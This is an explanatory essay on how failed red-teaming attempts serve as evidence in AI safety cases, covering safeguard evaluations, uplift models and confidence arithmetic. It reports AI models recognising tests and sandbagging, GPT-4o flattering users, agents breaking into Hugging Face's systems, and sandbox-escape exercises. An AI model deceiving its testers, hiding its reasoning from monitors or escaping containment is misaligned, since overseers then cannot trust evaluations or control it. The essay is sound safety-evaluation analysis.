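Panfilov and colleagues extended their curve to human red teamers by assuming they have a fixed exam score of about 90%. On that assumption, human attacks will succeed less often as models improve. Human red teams would then produce more null results, which would be fair evidence that a model is safe from people working alone but poor evidence that it is safe from people helped by a capable model. Testers can check for this by running the same attack with a series of increasingly capable attackers. If the success rate is still climbing at the strongest one available,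 a stronger attacker would probably succeed more often.

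## Failed red teaming as evidence in AI safety cases

After testing a language model, some developers now set out their reasons for releasing it in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries where failures can kill people followed. In safety cases for AI, failed attacks are often a large part of the evidence.

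### Inability arguments and safeguard arguments

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI. It distinguishes two kinds of safety case against misuse, and both can depend on a null result.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm. Testers give the model tasks that represent the dangerous capability, such as the steps of a cyberattack, with no protections in place. If the model scores below a threshold set beforehand, the developer concludes that it needs no protections. The null result is the testers' failure to draw out the capability, which can also happen because they prompted the model badly or gave it poor tools.

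A safeguard argument, which Shah and colleagues call "red teamed", applies to a model that does have the dangerous capability. Testers try to reach that capability by getting past the refusal training, filters and account checks, and the null result is their failure to do so.

Shah and colleagues call it naive to infer that if testers cannot cause a harmless stand-in for a harm, outsiders cannot cause the harm itself. Outsiders may put in much more effort. To compensate, they suggest giving the red team full knowledge of the protections, or having it attack a version with looser protections. They also recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who build the protections, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

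Attacking a loosened version of a system is like attacking a Go program that uses fewer search visits than it will in play. Weaknesses are easier to find in the loosened version, so failing to find one there is better evidence that the full version is robust than failing against the full version itself.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that although red teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. A safety case published about a month later is an attempt to relate the two.

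### What the red team does

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose assistant could help somebody cause large-scale harm, which rules out an inability argument. The developer instead claims that the protected assistant does not raise expected harm above a threshold, such as a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage per year. The developer sets this threshold by translating the risk levels in its own safety policy into numbers. The aim is to make the protected assistant about as risky as a less capable model with no protections.

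The case is about novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, who follow one particular route to harm. Experts have to argue separately that the assistant adds no serious risk in any other way. The evaluation works as follows:

1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red team members try to get the assistant to answer them. They can send any input, take the requests in any order and combine parts of several replies. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).
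3. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards.
4. The developer adds time for account bans. The system does not actually ban red team members, because this would waste their time and make the results erratic. It tells them when it would have banned them, and the developer adds the time that a separate team needed to get around the identity checks.
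5. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate how long attackers would need for any number of requests.

Several of these choices make the red team's job easier than a real attacker's. For example, the red team can start with the easiest requests, while a novice needs answers in a useful order. The developer hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them bonuses for succeeding and makes sure they own no shares in the company. It also drops contractors who do much worse than the others, in case they have become bored. All this should raise the red team's detection power, though the safety case includes no estimate of it.

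### Turning hours into harm

Clymer and colleagues then use an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what would happen without it. For each scenario,

expected harm per year = (attempts per year) × (damage per success) × (average chance that an attempt succeeds)

The chance of success depends on how long the attacker is prepared to work. Experts estimate it for a world without the assistant, then use the results of capability tests to estimate it for a world with the unprotected assistant. The safeguards enter the model as a delay. Suppose that a novice sends Q requests per month to an unprotected assistant, and that getting r requests past the safeguards takes V(r) extra months. Then

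chance with safeguards after (r/Q + V(r)) months = chance without safeguards after r/Q months

An attacker who faces safeguards has the same chance of success as one who doesn't, but reaches it later. Here is the calculation with made-up numbers, for safeguards that double the time an attacker needs and ten attempts a year:

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
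|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 6 months | 30% | 0.3% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 20% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.034 | 0.37 | 0.125 |

*The 0.3% in the last column is the chance of success after six weeks with an unprotected assistant.*

The protected assistant adds 0.125 − 0.034 = 0.091 successes per year, so the developer can release it if the threshold is 0.1. With 12 attempts per year instead of ten, the assistant would add 0.109 and exceed the threshold, even though the red team's results are the same. A null result can therefore be excellent evidence about the safeguards and still leave the overall risk very uncertain.

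Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters and some false assumptions, but write that a developer can choose cautious parameter values. Too much caution would make the evaluation raise false alarms and burden developers for no benefit.

### A claim about cost

This safety case doesn't require the safeguards to be unbreakable. In the made-up example, safeguards that quadrupled an attacker's time could remove the added risk entirely, even if every attacker eventually got past them. This would happen if three weeks with an unprotected assistant gave the same 0.1% chance as three months with no assistant.

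A failed search can support a hypothesis about how much effort a jailbreak takes. But if the red team gets no requests answered, the developer has no successes to extrapolate from and knows only that the delay is probably longer than the time the team spent. Suppose that ten people each work for 100 hours and find nothing. By the rule of three, people like them could still find a universal jailbreak as often as once every 333 hours, if the rate is constant. That is about eight working weeks, which would deter some novices but not one who is prepared to spend a year.

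One attacker's expected delay is also the wrong figure if attackers share what they find. At that rate, 100 hobbyists who each spent 40 hours would expect to find about 12 universal jailbreaks in total, and any one of the finders could post theirs online for others to use. The red team in the example safety case can therefore search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could.

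A claim about how much work an exploit takes fits the evidence better than a claim that exploits are impossible. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, concludes that people can consistently get around the safeguards on the most advanced models, but that developers' efforts have greatly increased the work this takes.

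### Updating the estimate after release

Once the assistant is public, far more people can look for a way past its safeguards than any red team contains. Clymer and colleagues have the developer follow three policies:

- Before release, test both the model's capabilities and its safeguards, and release it only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
- After release, keep the red team working, possibly through a bounty programme, and keep recalculating the risk.
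- If the estimate is heading for the threshold, fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

The developer also retrains the filters and the assistant every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so a novice who finds one may get only a few answers out of it.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices who had just gained full access still needed time to use it. A developer who had been wrong about the safeguards would then have time to recover. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak does not attract more attackers. The result also does not hold for harms that somebody could cause within a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

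Under this arrangement, the red team's original null result no longer has to show that no serious weakness exists, only that one is unlikely to do much damage before the developer notices it. The developer must then be good at noticing weaknesses, and a month with no sign of an attack after release is evidence of safety only if the monitoring would have detected one.

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, presents the case as one of several possible paths. A developer could instead argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, or try to make society better at withstanding it, for example by hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

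### How sure each supporting claim must be

A safety case has many supporting claims, and its conclusion can fail if any one of them is false. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of an inability argument about cyber misuse. They calculated that to be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each of the seven components.

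They reached this figure by two methods. The first assumes the components are independent and multiplies their probabilities, and 0.993^7 is about 0.95. The second adds the doubts, so a total doubt of 5% spread evenly over seven components allows about 0.7% for each. This gives a worst-case figure that holds even when the components are not independent. With only 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion would be about 70% by the first method and 65% by the second.

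The example safety case for safeguards has ten lowest-level claims with evidence attached, so by the same arithmetic each would need about 99.5%. The red team's results bear directly on only a few of them. Expert assessment is the only evidence listed for the claims that the harmful requests are representative and that the uplift model is conservative.

A failed search rarely provides 99.3% confidence that a system has no serious weakness. For someone who starts out thinking a weakness is as likely as not, a single failed search would need a detection power of 99.3%, meaning a 99.3% chance of finding a weakness that exists. The attacks on nine successive Go programs had a detection power of about two thirds. At that rate, it would take five independent failed searches to reach 99.3% confidence, or six for someone who started out 80% sure that a weakness existed. Repeated searches by the same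 method are not independent.

Barrett and colleagues caution that their result applies to claims that must all hold. Two different arguments for the same conclusion could support each other, so neither would need such high confidence. A developer can also make a weaker claim with more confidence, for example by bounding the probability of a harm instead of claiming that there is no risk. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues similarly claim only that expected harm stays below a threshold.

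Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders explicitly to attack the safety case and find mistakes in its argument. If the outsiders found no flaw, that would be another null result, and its strength as evidence would depend on how likely they were to find a flaw if one existed.

### How the test differs from a game

Much of the best evidence about failed searches for exploits comes from games, but deployed language models differ from game-playing agents in ways that affect how much a failed search shows about robustness.

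| | Go program | Deployed language model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Frozen copy | Developer can change the model and its filters |
| Possible inputs | Legal moves on one board | Any text, and often images, files or web pages |
| Conditions in test and use | Same rules | Different users, tools and tasks |
| Success | The rules decide who won | A person or program has to judge |
| Attacker's budget | Often comparable to the tester's | May be far larger than the tester's |
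| Behaviour under test | Same as in any other game | May change if the model recognises the test |
| Response to an attack | None | Developer can detect it, patch the weakness and ban the user |

Most of these differences make a null result weaker evidence for language models. Go has an enormous number of positions, but an opponent can only make legal moves, and the tester's exploiter can make the same moves as any other opponent. A language model agent (a model that takes actions for a user, such as editing files or browsing the web) may encounter material in use that no tester thought to include. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, notes that results for agents can depend heavily on the surrounding software and the test set-up. It calls for evaluation reports to state the system version, the method for drawing out the behaviour, the criteria for success and the assumptions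 that connect the test to the risk.

Attackers' effort is also harder to compare for language models than for Go programs. Researchers who attack a Go program can report their compute as a share of what it took to train the program, and others can judge whether they could use more. Nobody knows how much effort the attackers of a popular language model will put in. The example safety case deals with this by covering only novices, so a failed attack by its red team shows little about what a criminal organisation or a state could do.

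The developer's ability to respond can make failed red teaming stronger evidence of safety. An exploiter can lose millions of games to a downloaded copy of KataGo at no risk, and the copy doesn't change in response. Somebody who attacks a hosted language model leaves a record of each attempt and may lose the account before finding anything that works. If an attack succeeds, the developer can train the filters on it. An attacker in practice may therefore need far more time than a red team working without bans. But frequent changes also make a null result less useful, because it applies to the system that the red team attacked, which may no longer exist a week later.

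None of these advantages applies to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download. Its users can switch off the external filters, and nobody can ban them or patch their copies. They can also retrain the model to be harmful, whereas a Go exploiter does not change its target. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) reports that developers seldom test for this, although the best open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

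### Models that recognise a test

A Go program plays the same way against a tester as against a hobbyist, but some language models can now tell when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently. A model could also deliberately underperform to hide a capability that testers are looking for, which researchers call sandbagging.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations, finds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The Singapore Consensus describes a case in which the research organisation Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6 and the model often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence about whether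 the model was aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

How much test recognition weakens the evidence depends on what the model recognises. Suppose a model would respond harmfully to 1 in 1,000 ordinary prompts, but recognises nine in ten test prompts and always behaves well on those. Its harm rate in the test is then 1 in 10,000, so testers would need about 30,000 prompts instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response. That is laborious but possible. If the model recognises the test environment itself, however, it would behave well on every prompt there, and adding more would not help.

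Inability arguments are the most vulnerable to deliberate underperformance, because it produces the same low score that would be taken as evidence of inability. Testers can reduce this risk by looking for capabilities that ordinary prompting misses, using a version of the model without refusal training, giving it tools, or making small changes to its weights and internal activity. The password-locked models described earlier are one way to check whether such methods work.

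A model that behaves well only during tests could make failed red teaming misleading. Clymer and colleagues give two reasons to discount this possibility in safeguard arguments against human misuse. The first, which is reasonable, is that the model would have to behave well in tests and then help novices cause a catastrophe, and it is hard to see why training would produce that combination of goals. The second is that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. That claim was about the models of early 2025, and it has weakened as evaluation awareness has grown. These answers are also little help when the danger comes from the model itself, because a model with bad goals could have a reason to behave well only while it is being tested.

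### Official statements, and a reply

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) says that when red teams identify no risks, this "does not imply that those risks are low". It notes that testers often miss bugs, especially when their access or resources are limited. What a red team finds also depends on who is in it, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they can make and which tools the model has. One exercise could therefore find no failures in a model even if another would find several.

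The Singapore Consensus similarly describes the worst behaviour found in a test as only a lower bound on the worst harm a model could do, just as an exploiter's success in a game gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is. It cites OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to identify how excessively the model agreed with its users, and it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. The Consensus concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

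A null result does not prove safety, as these statements say, but it can be strong evidence when exploits in similar systems are common. The Singapore Consensus itself cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 exploits against 19 commercially deployed systems, an average of about 3,200 each. Suppose participants had attacked a twentieth system just as hard and found nothing. Even if that system were a thousand times harder to exploit than the average, they would have expected to find about three exploits, with only about a 4% chance of finding none. The null result would therefore be good evidence that the system was far more robust than the others.

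This reply has limits. Many of the 60,000 exploits may have been variations on a few ideas, in which case the count exaggerates how thorough the search was. The participants might also have been unfamiliar with the twentieth system. And a system a thousand times harder to exploit in a competition could still be easy to exploit with a better method, as the Go programs that fell to new attacks showed. The null result would rule out only a weakness that this crowd commonly finds.

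Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, object to relying on failed attacks for a different reason. They argue that safety cases for advanced AI tend to present a system as safe because its developer cannot find problems with it at release. Aircraft engines, they write, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. Engineers also test engines before use, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but the tests are only one part of the argument that the engines are safe.

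Good design lowers the probability that a weakness exists before anyone starts searching, so the same null result leaves less doubt. Someone who is 20% sure that a system has a serious weakness, and then sees a search with a detection power of two thirds fail, should think it about 8% likely. Someone who started at 80% would still be at 57%, as calculated earlier for the Go programs. Nobody yet knows which decisions in training reliably prevent weaknesses in AI systems, so their developers have less evidence of good design to offer than engine makers do.

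### How developers used null results in 2026

Several companies have published frameworks that commit them to extra precautions once a model reaches a given level of danger. According to the International AI Safety Report, most of these frameworks begin with a test of the model's capabilities. If the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, they commonly require an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case, often based partly on red teaming.

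Developers have begun to find inability arguments hard to make. In 2025, several announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their thresholds, and added safeguards as a precaution. This was a sensible response to inconclusive tests, because they did not take a failure to demonstrate danger as proof of safety. By July 2026, when the Singapore Consensus appeared, multiple developers could no longer rule out that their models posed a high risk of biological misuse. The argument for releasing those models depends more heavily on the safeguards, and therefore on red teams' failure to get past them.

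Bengio and colleagues observe in the international report that the frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power. A developer that wanted to follow the example safety case would therefore have to choose its own threshold. Outside checks on whether companies keep to their frameworks also remain limited.

OpenAI has moved towards safety cases that also cover training. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines for the stage of training that uses reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as treating safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Among other things,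 the guidelines recommend:

- tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further work
- keeping automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide signs of misbehaviour from the systems that monitor that reasoning
- repeatedly attacking the sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) that contain models during training, using partly trained versions of the most advanced models.

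The first two recommendations protect the value of a clean test result as evidence, since a model that recognises a test or hides its reasoning can pass for the wrong reasons. The guidelines also cover training, which partly meets Feakins and colleagues' call for a through-life approach, but they do not cover release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The company had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

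One common reason for a null result is that the attacker is much weaker than the target, and using the strongest models as attackers avoids this. Blind spots that the attackers share with the sandboxed models also matter less than usual, because a model cannot escape through a gap it cannot find. This protection lasts only until OpenAI trains a more capable model. A model that deliberately underperformed as an attacker would also make the sandbox look secure.

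OpenAI does not rely on these exercises alone. It says the Hugging Face incident showed that sandboxing is not enough for highly capable models, and it now also monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal uses in which they have tools. As a positive control, OpenAI could run the same exercise on a copy of the environment that failed in July, without telling its models where the weakness was, and record how often they break out. As with attacks on older versions of KataGo, breaking out would prove little about the rebuilt system, but failing to break out would show that the exercise has little value.
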